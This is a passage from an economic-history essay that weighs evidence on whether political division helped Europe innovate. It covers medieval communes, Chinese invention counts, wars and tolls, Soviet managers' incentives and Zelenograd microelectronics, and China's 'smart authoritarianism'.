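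Serafinelli and Tabellini find little support for wealth as an alternative explanation, although a rich merchant class could both demand self-rule and pay for paintings. Except in a few disciplines, neither growth in a city's population nor a rise in real wages predicted more notable people. The wage evidence covers only 18 cities, but it helps address one of the main worries about the whole subject, that growth may shape politics rather than the other way round.

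Serafinelli and Tabellini also use an instrument, the proportion of other cities in the region that were communes. Self-government spread in regional waves, often when outside rulers were weak. Towns in northern Italy gained autonomy while popes and emperors fought each other. This method gives an effect nearly twice as large, an increase of about 47 per cent. It assumes that a regional wave affected creativity in a city only by making that city a commune. This is doubtful, since the same wave could bring trade or new laws to the whole region. They adjust for notable births in nearby cities, but that can only partly solve the problem.

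The early data are also very sparse. More cities became communes in the twelfth century than in any other, yet the database has only 45 notable births from that century and 79 from the next. The records come largely from Wikipedia and similar sources, and a self-governing city that celebrated its painters may have left better evidence of them. Fame is an imperfect measure of invention because the list includes actors and novelists as well as engineers. In Britain, however, places with more notable births also produced more of the lesser-known mechanics and engineers who improved industrial machinery.

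Most of this evidence concerns division within states, and it fits the idea that more gets tried when local people can act without a distant ruler's approval. But communes ranged from English boroughs, which governed themselves under a strong king, to some Italian communes that were practically independent states. Serafinelli and Tabellini separately record whether a city belonged to a large state. Cities in large states had slightly fewer notable births, but the difference disappears after adjusting for nearby cities, while the effect of being a commune remains. The evidence for self-government is therefore firmer than the evidence for small states. However, the adjustment may hide part of a real effect of state size, because a city's neighbours often belonged to the same large state.

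Cities that became state capitals saw about as large an increase in notable births as cities that became self-governing communes, which complicates the case for divided power. Better records may explain some of the increase in capitals, but a ruler's court could also pay for artists and scholars. Mozart, for instance, moved to Vienna when it was the seat of an imperial court.

### Inventions under divided and united China

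China was sometimes united and sometimes divided, so historians can also compare these periods of its history. The economist Yasheng Huang does this in his book *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). According to a Jesus College, Cambridge, summary of one of his talks, he compiled 10,350 entries on Chinese inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. He took them from Joseph Needham's *Science and Civilisation in China* and a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His inventiveness score peaks in the divided centuries between the Han and Sui dynasties, from about 220 to 580, and declines afterwards.

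Huang connects the decline with the way later dynasties secured their rule. The Sui began to select officials by examination, and their successors made the examinations the main way to gain power. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, he thinks this system promoted conformity, and that what kept dynasties stable also harmed innovation. But in another talk, described in Stanford REAP's *Lessons of History*, he says technological success needs both "scale", such as government support, and "scope", meaning diversity and competition, so he does not recommend division alone.

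His study is the only one of these four that counts inventions directly, but it gives them all the same weight, so a minor improvement to a plough counts as much as printing. Dating a technique by the first text that mentions it can also place it too late. The *Qimin yaoshu*, a farming manual from the 530s or 540s, describes many techniques that peasants may have used for generations, and this method would assign them to the divided period even if farmers invented them under the Han. Adjusting for population is also difficult, because officials in the divided centuries failed to register many people, and an undercount makes the period look more inventive per head.

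Even if the peak is real, Huang's totals cannot show whether reunification or the examinations did more harm, because the two arrived at almost the same time. Reunification ended the rivalry between states, and the examinations gradually gave the court more control over what ambitious people studied. The divided centuries were also when Buddhism spread through China and many northerners fled south, and either could have stimulated new techniques. If division was the cause, inventiveness should have risen again in later divided periods, such as the tenth century, and a consistent rise would be much stronger evidence than a single peak. Chase's finding that gunpowder weapons developed faster in a divided China offers some support, but rulers at war have a special reason to improve weapons.

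### How far this goes beyond comparing Europe with China

The European studies improve on the bare comparison because they rule out some of its easiest explanations. Europe's soil or religion cannot explain why a city grew after it changed rulers, nor can a general European talent for commerce explain why some Prussian towns made more cloth than others with the same number of looms.

But comparisons inside Europe also remove whatever all European cities had in common. Suppose fear of rivals made every European king a little more careful with his merchants. Cities that never changed hands would have gained as much as those that did, so Schönholzer and Weese would find no effect. They would also miss the harm if constant preparation for war had raised taxes everywhere. We therefore cannot learn from their results how rich the same cities would have been under one empire. To estimate that, we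 still need counterfactuals like Scheidel's or comparisons with China.

The better-designed studies also test the original claim only indirectly. City size, cloth output and fame are useful measures, but none of them counts new techniques, and no study here measures how long governments kept harmful policies. On this evidence, political division probably mattered to Europe's development, but we can't determine how much of the Great Divergence it explains or whether rival states mattered more than self-governing towns.

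## What did division cost, and where did it fail to bring growth?

Comparing Europe with China helps show what division cost Europe. In *Before and Beyond Divergence*, Rosenthal and Wong (2011) argue that Europe was poor for much of its history because it was at war. They think China's rulers had sensible economic policies by the standards of the time. The Qing court promoted farming, kept taxes low and mostly left internal trade alone.

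### Tolls, borders and armies

Ming and Qing officials collected few taxes on goods in transit and limited what local authorities could charge. This made China close to a free-trade area the size of Europe. Rosenthal and Wong cite research by Carol Shiue, who found that China's grain markets were highly integrated. When a harvest failed in one province, merchants could bring in grain from another without paying several rulers along the way. However, trade restrictions under the Ming held back growth and encouraged smuggling.

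In *Freedom and Growth* (2000), the economic historian S. R. Epstein blamed much of Europe's high cost of trading on the failure of its many jurisdictions to coordinate. Lords, towns and guilds held rights to tolls, markets and monopolies, and each would lose by giving them up alone. Epstein therefore thought premodern Europe suffered more from weak sovereigns than from overbearing ones.

Tolls on a river illustrate the problem. Suppose merchants send 100 boats a year if passage is free, and one boat fewer for each penny of total toll. A single ruler earns most by charging 50 pence, which leaves 50 boats and brings in 2,500 pence. Four lords who set their tolls separately will charge 20 pence each, so only 20 boats sail and the lords together collect 1,600 pence. Each lord would earn more if all four charged 12½ pence, but any one of them could then gain by raising his toll, because he would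 keep the whole increase while all four shared the loss of traffic. A king who could overrule the lords could charge merchants less in total and still collect more. This is mainly a cost of division within states, so a kingdom could reduce it without joining an empire.

War also kept merchants from working where their costs were lowest. After Spanish troops sacked Antwerp in 1576, merchants looked for safety in the northern Netherlands, and Amsterdam became the largest city in the region. London later took business from Amsterdam, although goods bound for the Continent then had to cross the Channel. Rosenthal and Wong think England's wars with the Dutch were a major cause of this shift to London.

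Every ruler needed an army because his neighbours had armies, though rulers shared some of the expense. Wilson, in *The Paradox of European History*, points out that almost no European state has fought a war without outside help. Governments obtained recruits, whole armies, warships and loans from abroad. This reduced duplication, but Wilson also thinks it made wars larger and more intense.

### How war may have encouraged machinery

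Rosenthal and Wong credit all this fighting with one large unintended benefit. Labour cost more in towns than in villages, because food had to come in from the countryside and disease was worse. Capital was cheaper there, because lenders could monitor borrowers more easily. Crafts that needed little equipment therefore did better in villages, and those that needed a lot did better in towns. War shifted this balance in favour of towns, because their walls protected tools and cloth that soldiers could easily carry off from an undefended village.

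In their simplest model, a workshop is cheaper to run in a town if its capital per worker is above

*k* = (*w<sub>u</sub>* − *w<sub>c</sub>*) / (*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>u</sub>*)

where *w* is the wage, *r* is the yearly cost of capital, and *u* and *c* stand for town and countryside. Suppose a worker earns £12 a year in town and £10 in a village, and capital costs 6 per cent in town and 10 per cent in a village. The threshold is then £2 divided by 0.04, or £50 per worker. If the danger of war adds 4 percentage points to the cost of rural capital, the threshold falls to £25. A workshop with £30 of equipment per worker would be in a village in a peaceful country and in a town in a warlike one.

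Once the workshop is in town, its owner has a reason to replace expensive workers with equipment. Craftsmen who build and repair more equipment also learn how to improve it. Over several centuries, a continent at war could end up with less manufacturing than a peaceful one, but with more machinery. *Beyond divergence* (2011), a commentary on the book, bluntly summarises the argument as saying that China had no industrial revolution because it was too safe.

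The locations of workshops provide some support. As late as 1843, about 97 per cent of Chinese people lived outside walled cities. During the Dutch revolt against Spain, many rural industrial workers in the Low Countries moved to nearby towns for safety. After Louis XIV's wars ended, rural manufacturing spread in Holland, and the share of non-farming households nearly doubled. The historians who documented that change attributed it to population growth, but Rosenthal and Wong think the timing suggests that peace was the cause.

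England is harder to explain, because the Industrial Revolution began there even though manufacturers had little need of city walls. The navy protected villages as well as towns, and manufacturing spread through the countryside after the civil war ended in 1651. Rosenthal and Wong reply that centuries of urban manufacturing on the Continent had already shaped the technology that England used. They also suggest that borders kept English industry at home. Mons, in what is now Belgium, is not much farther from London than Manchester, and wages there were lower. In a single empire, English manufacturers might have moved to Mons instead of paying to develop machines. This second argument fits England better, but it has little to do with city walls.

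*War, Capital, and Wages* (2013), a review of Rosenthal and Wong's book, objects that the logic of its models sometimes seems to outweigh the historical facts. Walls may well have influenced where people worked, but linking that to the steam engine takes a long chain of inference, and they have little early Chinese data on wages or interest with which to test it. Even if they are right, this benefit does not depend on free thought or on separate powers at home, because a tyrant's subjects would also have moved their looms into town if the countryside was dangerous.

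### One strong enemy or several weaker ones

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) agree in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that Europe's division was wasteful, but they think it made Europe safer from collapse. Their model treats a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Enemies attack from one end or both, and the damage they do fades with distance inland. Each ruler chooses where to put his capital and the size of his army. The army's cost rises with the square of its strength, and it is less effective farther from the capital. A ruler who leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolution.

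A simplified example shows how the direction of the threat matters. Suppose an army of strength *M* costs *M*², and a ruler must match the enemy's strength at the frontier. An army loses 4 units of strength over half the continent's length and 1 unit over a quarter of it. The whole continent yields 60 in taxes, so two equal states would have 30 each.

| Threat | One empire, with 60 to spend | Two states, with 30 each |
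|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 at both ends | From a central capital it needs an army of 8, which costs 64. It cannot pay. | From a capital in the middle of its own half, each needs an army of 5, which costs 25. Both can pay. |
| Strength 6 at one end | With its capital at that frontier, it needs an army of 6, which costs 36. It can pay. | The exposed state needs the same army, which costs 36. It cannot pay. |

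An empire struggles against two enemies because its army has too far to travel, while a small state struggles against one strong enemy because it has too little money. China's situation was closer to that of a state with one strong enemy. Its most dangerous enemies came from the steppe to the north, while mountains, rainforest and sea protected its other sides. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south, and Magyars and later Mongols from the east.

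Ko and colleagues tested the Chinese half of the argument on records from 220 BC to 1839. Nomads attacked about 2.5 times a decade on average. One extra attack was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the chance that China was united in the same decade, but a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 points in the long run. This makes sense if an attack can break a weak state at first, but a continuing threat favours a larger one. When they used droughts and floods to isolate the effect of the attacks, the long-run estimate rose to about 20 points, but they warn against relying on it because bad weather could have affected unity in other ways.

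The location of China's capitals also fits Ko and colleagues' theory. Changan (modern Xi'an) or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, was the capital for more than four-fifths of the time China was united. Under the Han, the region around Changan had only about 4 per cent of the population. For Europe, however, Ko and colleagues have only one count of states per century, so they rely on narrative. Their theory also cannot explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats were receding, so they turn to city-states and the Catholic Church to explain it.

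### Lower taxes and worse collapses

In the model, two neighbouring states arm against each other even if no outsider threatens them, while an empire in the same position needs no army. An emperor may also find it cheaper to placate exposed regions with low taxes than to defend them. The tax figures are consistent with this prediction. In 1750, European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per head, or 27 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence. China's government collected 11.8 grams, or 6 per cent. By 1780, the European figure had risen to 77 grams and the Chinese figure had fallen to 9.

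These figures support the critics of Jones who denied that China's emperors were especially predatory, but do not show that taxes kept Europe poor. In 1750, the Dutch Republic collected 189 grams per head and England 109, and both were among the richest countries in Europe. Low taxes also hurt the Qing. After they conquered the last great nomadic empire in 1755, their real military spending shrank until the 1850s, and they were badly prepared when Britain attacked in 1839.

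The two competing states in the model also protect more of the continent than an empire would, because the armies they raise against each other can also stop outsiders. Ko and colleagues therefore expect an empire's population to grow faster in good times and fall further in bad ones. They count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than 5 million people, and two in Europe. Most of the victims died of hunger and disease. During the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third. After Rome fell, Europe's only comparable population loss came from the Black Death, not from a political collapse.

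The population figures are very uncertain. Governments in trouble lose count of their subjects, so official records exaggerate some of the falls in population. Ko and colleagues partly correct for this by using a modern estimate of 23 million for the late third century instead of the official 7 million. China also had more people to lose than any single European country. When the Mongols attacked, China was already divided between the Jin dynasty in the north and the Song in the south, so the Mongol case is a weaker example of an empire collapsing as a whole than it seems. The rebellion that nearly destroyed the Tang in the eighth century and the fall of the Ming in the seventeenth are better examples.

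Ko and colleagues suggest that these collapses hurt invention. Before modern records, much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a massacre or famine could quickly destroy what a growing population had slowly built up. They offer this as a conjecture and do not measure how many techniques China lost. If they are right, an empire could be as inventive as its rivals in most decades and still fall behind.

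### Prosperous empires and conquered cities

Song China is the best case for a large state. Better farming, better transport and extensive urban craft production supported a long commercial boom. The Song lost the north to a rival, the Jin, in the 1120s and moved their court to Hangzhou, which became a great manufacturing city. The boom shows that people did not need small states to be inventive, but because the Song faced rivals, it is much weaker evidence against the idea that rivalry encourages invention.

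Koyama reports that Andrade doubts whether Europe's states system can explain differences in military technology before the Qing peace, since Chinese armies had also fought and innovated. But Andrade accepts that competition between states drove military innovation. His evidence supports the link between rivalry and better weapons but weakens the contrast between a warring Europe and an always peaceful China. It also challenges Rosenthal and Wong, whose argument requires China to have been peaceful long before the Qing. They can reply that most of the fighting under the Ming took place on the frontier, where it did not threaten the average village workshop.

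The Greek and Italian city-states, by contrast, were divided and rich but did not stay independent. Archaeological evidence suggests that classical Greece grew for several centuries. On one set of estimates that Koyama cites, Britain's income per head did not exceed that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. Macedon and then Rome subdued the Greek cities. From 1494, French and Spanish armies fought over Italy, and Spain came to dominate much of it. Rosenthal and Wong blame war for ending the economic expansions centred on Italy and the Low Countries. Europe as a whole suffered less than the Italians because other states were still independent and could use what Italians had learned.

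Elsewhere, division brought neither lasting growth nor a successor to take the lead. Rosenthal and Wong list Southeast Asia, Mesoamerica and Africa between 500 and 1500 as places with many states and frequent wars, none of which was close to industrialising. They say wars in Southeast Asia destroyed so many people and so much capital that they resembled those of Europe's Dark Ages. They argue that too much violence destroys manufacturing, while too little lets it move back to the villages. This is plausible, but they do not say how much violence is too much, and until someone can measure that in advance, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

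India is an intermediate case. It had large empires, but Turchin notes that they were less continuous than those in the Near East. After 1707 the Mughal empire broke up into competing states, several of which hired European officers or copied European methods of war. Mysore fought the British with iron-cased rockets that British engineers later imitated. The East India Company, however, exploited the division by allying with some Indian rulers against others. It killed Mysore's ruler in 1799 and controlled most of India within another twenty years. Rivalry had encouraged better weapons, but a century of it was too short to show whether it would also have produced industry.

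Turchin lists many inventive groups of rival states besides Europe, including the Hanseatic League of northern trading cities and China in the Warring States period (475–221 BC). These examples make it less likely that Europe's inventiveness was a fluke. But his list includes only successes, and a fair count would also include divided regions that invented little. None of the other groups he lists reached sustained growth, so at most they show that rivalry can speed up invention for a while.

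### Had division paid off by 1800?

The case for division is weaker still if the California school is right about when Europe pulled ahead of China. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that China's markets, consumption and life expectancy were strikingly similar to Europe's well into the eighteenth century. If so, Europeans had by then gained only about enough from a thousand years of division to offset its costs and their later start.

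According to Koyama, the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimate that income per head began to rise much earlier than the California school allows. But Rosenthal and Wong weaken another argument for early dating, the low European interest rates that Mann cites. They point out that historians often compare long-term European loans secured on land with Chinese pawnshop loans, which cost 2 to 4 per cent a month. Small, risky loans are expensive everywhere. China also kept up large and costly water-control works, which suggests that capital was not severely short. The gap in published rates is therefore a poor guide to the difference in borrowing costs, though Chinese loans may still have been more expensive than European ones.

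A late divergence could still have early causes. Wong belongs to the California school, yet he and Rosenthal think the two economies were on different paths by 1500, long before incomes differed. Such a long delay makes the theory harder to test, as with Scheidel's much earlier First Great Divergence, because many other causes could have acted in the meantime.

### A narrower claim

These cases show that dividing a region is not enough to make it rich. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that growth is more likely where several medium-sized states share a culture and last for centuries. Unlike the city-states, such states could keep paying for their own defence, and when one stagnated, the others could carry on with its techniques. Koyama thinks Europe after Rome may have been the first region with such a set of states.

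Even Europe was only roughly a system of medium-sized states. Hundreds of tiny principalities and free cities survived beside France, Spain and England. According to Wilson, most of them disappeared in the wars between 1792 and 1866, after British industrialisation had begun. Many had survived by supplying soldiers and money to larger neighbours, so Europe's system depended on small states as well as medium-sized ones.

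The narrower claim may also just describe Europe, since its supporters chose the conditions knowing which region had succeeded. China's Warring States are the closest thing to a second case. Seven major states shared much of their culture and fought for more than two centuries. Their rulers promoted irrigation and better iron tools, minted coins and taxed a growing trade, while their philosophers founded most of the great Chinese schools of thought. Then Qin, one of the seven, conquered the others. Nobody can know what the seven would have achieved with another thousand years of independence, roughly as long as Europe's states had.

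## Did the Soviet Union and other fused regimes innovate less?

The Soviet Union is a clearer test of fusion than any of the old empires, because its government controlled factories and laboratories directly and faced a strong rival abroad. It also trained many engineers and spent a large share of its income on research. If it still produced few new techniques, the concentration of power at home is one of the most likely causes.

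### New products for civilians

In *Innovation and Dynamism*, János Kornai, the economist who introduced the soft budget constraint, concludes that capitalism produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that socialist countries at most developed new military products. His examples of revolutionary products include the computer, the mobile phone and the internet.

His selection rule favours this conclusion. He counts only civilian products, which leaves out the field in which the Soviet Union did best. A product also has to sell widely to be called revolutionary, and socialist factories sold little in the West. Poorer countries would probably have introduced fewer consumer goods under any government. Even so, the complete absence of socialist products is striking. If each product had only a one-in-ten chance of coming from a socialist country, a list of fifty would include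 none of theirs about one time in 200.

Czechoslovakia was highly developed before the communists took power, so its record helps separate the effects of politics from those of poverty. Pelikan (1990), in *Evolution of Structures, Schumpeter Efficiency, and a Limit to Socialist Economic Reforms*, uses it as a striking example of a country that then failed to develop new high-technology industries. He thinks Soviet successes in space and weapons hid the same failure from many Western observers, though people living under socialism noticed it much earlier. Czechoslovakia had also lost much of its trade with the West, which may explain part of its decline.

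### Why a factory manager avoided new machines

Berliner's *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976) looked for the cause in the choices managers faced. The state judged managers by what Granick (1978) calls success indicators, and paid them bonuses for meeting their targets. Planners also based each new target partly on past performance. Bain, Miller and colleagues call this the ratchet in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*.

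Suppose a manager has to make 1,000 pumps a quarter. He gets 300 roubles for reaching the target and 1 rouble for each extra pump. A new machine would let him make 1,200, but installing it would cut production to 800 for one quarter.

| Quarter | Target | Output | Bonus with the new machine | Bonus without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (installation) | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 300 |
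| 3 and later | 1,200 | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |

The manager loses 300 roubles in the first quarter and gains 200 in the second. After that, he has to make 200 more pumps than before to earn the same bonus. If the planners left his target at 1,000, the machine would more than pay for itself by the third quarter. The higher target also leaves him less room for accidents. If a late delivery of steel holds him to 1,100 pumps, he now gets no bonus, whereas under the old target he would have earned 400 roubles.

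Managers in capitalist firms dislike disruption too, but a competitor may take their customers if they put off adopting a better machine for too long. Berliner compared competition to an invisible foot that kicks firms into changing. Soviet managers rarely had to fear losing customers, and they could usually count on a rescue if their factories lost money.

Berliner's explanation is persuasive about the direction of the effect but cannot be used to estimate its size. According to a review of *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*, he warned that anyone who insisted on quantitative research on individual firms would have to study another economy.

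The government knew about these incentives and failed to fix them, which is also evidence of an adaptation penalty. A 1965 reform gave more weight to sales and profit in judging managers, but the ministries continued to set targets. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) listed managers' lack of incentive to take risks among the reasons for the country's lag in computing. It described many of these problems as well recognised, but doubted that the entrenched bureaucracy could correct them in the foreseeable future.

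### Zelenograd

Zelenograd, a new town on the edge of Moscow, was the Soviet attempt to build a Silicon Valley. The electronics minister, Alexander Shokin, wanted a single centre for microelectronics, where research institutes would work beside pilot plants and hand their designs to factories elsewhere. He needed the consent of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, so in May 1962 he took him to a Leningrad laboratory to see a desktop computer and a tiny radio. The government approved the centre that August.

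The decision shows how quickly a fused regime could act once its leader liked an idea. Malashevich and Malashevich report in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that 12,800 people worked at the center by early 1971. By 1976 the center headed a group of 39 enterprises with almost 80,000 employees.

The head of the Leningrad laboratory was Alfred Sarant, an American electrical engineer. He had belonged to the same Communist cell as Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for passing atomic secrets to Soviet agents. Sarant fled in 1950 and became Filipp Staros in the Soviet Union. *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics* (Kuchment, 1985) bases its account of him mainly on interviews with former colleagues who had emigrated. They said he planned Zelenograd, and he became its deputy director for research while still running his Leningrad laboratory.

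Leningrad's party officials objected to Staros, a foreigner, running a secret laboratory and hiring Jews and people outside the party on merit. In October 1964 Staros wrote to Khrushchev to complain about them and Shokin. Khrushchev fell from power a few days later, and the letter went to Shokin. By one émigré's account, Shokin told Staros that the Communist Party had created Soviet microelectronics, and that he had better realise it. Staros lost his Zelenograd post early in 1965. When he died in 1979, none of his computers was in mass production.

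Malashevich and Malashevich think this story gives Staros far too much credit. They describe him as one contributor among many, who stopped coming to Zelenograd because he had wanted to be its director. One of them worked for a Zelenograd chip maker, and they quote former directors who disliked Staros, while Kuchment's witnesses admired him. But in both versions, Staros had no way to carry on without the party's approval. An engineer in California who quarrelled with his employer could join another firm or start one. By 1965, seventeen American firms were already making integrated circuits.

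Scholars also disagree about how far Zelenograd fell behind. Malashevich and Malashevich claim that its designs were never more than three years behind the world's best between 1964 and 1980. Intel introduced a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974, and the Zelenograd firm Angstrem followed in 1975. Malashevich and Malashevich say both firms were selling 64-kilobit chips in 1979, but the CIA analysts thought the Soviets probably had only samples of such a chip by the early 1980s. The analysts also estimated that the American lead in 1985 was much longer than three years.

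| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Random-access memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

The analysts compared the dates when each country first delivered similar civilian products. They thought allowing for quality and volume would add at least several years to the Soviet lag. Firms outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) had already estimated that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States.

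The difference in volume may partly reconcile the two accounts, because a pilot plant can make a few good chips long before a factory can make a million. Malashevich and Malashevich themselves say that the state did not build enough factories. Zelenograd's pilot plants therefore had to take on mass production, which left them less capacity to develop new processes. Low output also slowed learning. Large American manufacturers credited much of their progress to high volumes, which let them quickly find the steps that produced faulty chips.

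The lag had other causes besides fusion. Seventeen Western-aligned countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, so its engineers had to develop many materials and machines that an American firm could buy. Soviet officials also chose to copy Western chips, which tended to keep them behind. In a review of Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, the economist Flamm (2024) points out that capitalist chip firms also tried to follow the leader, usually with poor results. Early producers had lower costs because they had made more chips. But a capitalist firm that chose badly did not commit its whole country to the same strategy.

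Several of the CIA's other explanations follow more directly from concentrated power. Secrecy kept laboratories from learning about one another's work, so they duplicated it. The country paid for several attempts but got much less of the benefit, since nobody could copy a success they had not heard of. Soviet officials also restricted access to computers because they feared that computers would weaken their control of information. This resembles the political replacement effect that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

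### Catching up and going first

Frey (2025) argues in *How Progress Ends* that decentralised systems are better at exploring new techniques, while bureaucracies are good at scaling up techniques that already work. This would explain both the early growth and the later stall, since an institution that serves a country well during catch-up growth can hold it back at the technological frontier.

The difference lies partly in what officials can check, as with Qian and Xu's bureaucratic review. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, an article based on the book, Frey says Soviet planners could manage standardised production but lacked benchmarks for judging a factory's performance when technology was uncertain. They could not easily tell whether a chip laboratory had failed because its engineers were lazy or because its idea was impossible. In Silicon Valley, many start-ups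 tried different ideas at once, so nobody needed to know in advance which would work.

Output could grow fast for some time without closing the technical gap. The CIA's *USSR*, a report on electronic instruments, put the growth of Soviet instrument output at 15 per cent a year over the decade to 1976, enough to quadruple it. The instruments were still about ten years behind those of the West and Japan. A constant lag means that Soviet techniques were improving about as fast as Western ones, which is respectable for a follower but little evidence of original invention.

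Copying could also go wrong when the leading technology changed. The Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory made from coated wires. The Japanese supplier handed it over in December 1976, the same year it stopped making such memory. In its first eighteen months the factory produced less than 5 per cent of its rated output, because Soviet metals were too poor in quality.

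Japan followed a milder version of the same course. Its firms owned shares in their suppliers and worked closely with them to improve Western products. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research aimed at improving production methods, while American firms concentrated on new products. Frey argues that these close ties became a handicap when software mattered more than hardware, because they left little room for newcomers. In the United States, antitrust action had made IBM sell its software separately and broken up the telephone company AT&T.

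The comparison with Japan supports Frey's distinction but complicates the case against fused regimes. Japan was a democracy with private firms and independent courts. Frey also describes western European democracies that grew quickly with American methods and then struggled with computers. If close economic coordination alone can cause this problem, we cannot blame the whole Soviet stall on the fusion of all four kinds of power. But Japan was held back much less. Its firms took the lead in memory chips from American firms in the 1980s, which the Soviet Union never came close to doing.

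Frontier research can also thrive in a very large organisation. Jewell, in a review of *How Progress Ends*, cites Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, whose regulated telephone monopoly paid for long-term research. Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor in 1947. Flamm adds that the American military bought the first chips, which were expensive, and that an industry consortium with government money later helped cut the time between generations of chip-making equipment from three years to two. These cases suggest that central funding is not always harmful. But AT&T's owners did not run the country or control its courts or army, and other firms could also develop the transistor.

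### Rockets and secret chips

Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in 1961. A theory that fused regimes can only catch up has to explain these achievements.

Rockets suited central direction unusually well. The Soviet government had a strong reason to fund them because it feared an American attack. Although the technique was new, the goal was clear, and officials could see whether a rocket had reached orbit. Designers also competed in rival bureaus, such as those headed by Sergei Korolev and Vladimir Chelomei, much as fighter aircraft designers did. This gave the state some of the benefits of independent attempts in a field where it wanted results and had little to fear from its own engineers.

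Soviet military electronics may have been better than the civilian record suggests. Flamm reports that the CIA was dismissive of them, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had more respect for Soviet engineers. In the mid-1980s, the NSA found devices that recorded what staff typed on electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The devices, which were inside the typewriters, dated from the mid-1970s and reportedly contained some of the most advanced circuits of that time. Civilian products therefore reflect what ordinary factories could get much more than what Soviet engineers could design.

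The military advantage shrank as weapons came to depend on cheap computing. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Miller writes that the Soviet Union had no response to American precision weapons in the 1980s because it could not produce the necessary computing power. He told Big Think that the large American civilian market was critical to the chip industry. Purchases by millions of customers paid for better factories, and a ministry could not easily replace them by ordering a few hundred excellent guidance computers.

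### Democracies and autocracies

Studies of many countries provide evidence beyond the Soviet Union, but they disagree. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen found in 2015 that technical change is faster in democracies. He measured it by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by additional labour and capital. In his theory, dictators restrict civil liberties to protect themselves, which slows the spread of useful information.

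Gao and co-authors (2017) compared countries that became democratic with countries that did not, before and after the change. They found no effect of democracy on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality. Democracies produce more patents on average, but on this evidence becoming a democracy is not the reason.

Both results could be true, because productivity and patents measure different things. Productivity rises when a country adopts a foreign machine or moves workers out of badly run firms, and neither requires a new invention. Patents track invention more closely, but they miss improvements that firms keep secret, and poor countries file few of them under any government. A new democracy may also need decades to build good universities and laboratories.

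The two studies appear to conflict with Frey's argument, though. If concentrated power does the most harm at the frontier, democracy should affect patents more than productivity, and the studies suggest the reverse. But most countries in such samples are far from the frontier, so the averages are weak evidence about the few that are close to it. Democracy is also not the same as divided power. A dictator may leave private firms largely alone, while an elected government may protect a few large ones, so a study that sorts countries by their elections can miss the difference that matters most to Frey.

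## Has China escaped the penalty?

China is the only one-party state that has come close to the technological frontier in many industries at once, so it tests Frey's argument more directly than an average across many countries can. The Communist Party controls the army, the courts and the press, and appoints provincial leaders. The state owns all the land and the largest banks. But private firms dominate much of the economy, so China's regime is less fused than the Soviet Union's was. The disagreement about China's success is largely over whether it came from the party's control or from people acting outside that control.

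### Lind's smart authoritarianism

Many Western scholars used to expect China to stall once it ran out of techniques to copy. They had in mind what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles growth and one who loosens it may lose power. The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues in *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) that China's leaders loosened control enough to allow growth without losing power.

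Lind calls China's approach "smart authoritarianism" and summarises it in a Chatham House essay, *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025). The party trained a skilled workforce, let students and scientists join research networks abroad, and brought in foreign firms whose techniques Chinese firms could learn. It allowed private companies, commercial media and good universities, as long as it could oversee them. It also became more selective about repression. Censors often slow access to unwelcome material or bury it under other content instead of blocking it, and the police try to act before a protest starts. Lind told Hendrix in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (2026) that Chinese leaders had studied how Singapore's ruling party built a high-tech economy without losing power.

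Her evidence is mostly about results. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Chinese firms lead or compete closely in electric vehicles, clean energy, telecommunications equipment and commercial drones. In AI, China rivals the United States in publications, patents and venture capital.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fused regime can only catch up. *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (Bequelin 2026) quotes Lind's concession that China has been better at process innovation than at science-based invention. Frey said much the same about Japan. But a firm that makes batteries more cheaply than anyone ever has is no longer copying, and many of its methods must be new.

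However, Lind told Hendrix that a regime trying to have both control and innovation will leave some growth and some innovation "on the table", and that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, knows this. She describes an innovation penalty that China can withstand. Her test is whether China can compete with the United States as a great power, and a country of 1.4 billion people could pass it even with a large penalty. She points out that the Soviet Union was a dangerous rival with less than half of American output.

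Bequelin doubts that smart authoritarianism explains the growth at all. China opened up when world trade was expanding, and it had a huge home market and a large diaspora of entrepreneurs. Its modernisation resembled that of South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, which had very different political systems. He thinks authoritarian rule may have mattered most in supplying factories with rural migrants who had few rights and no independent unions. If so, it helped China manufacture cheaply, which doesn't mean it helped China invent.

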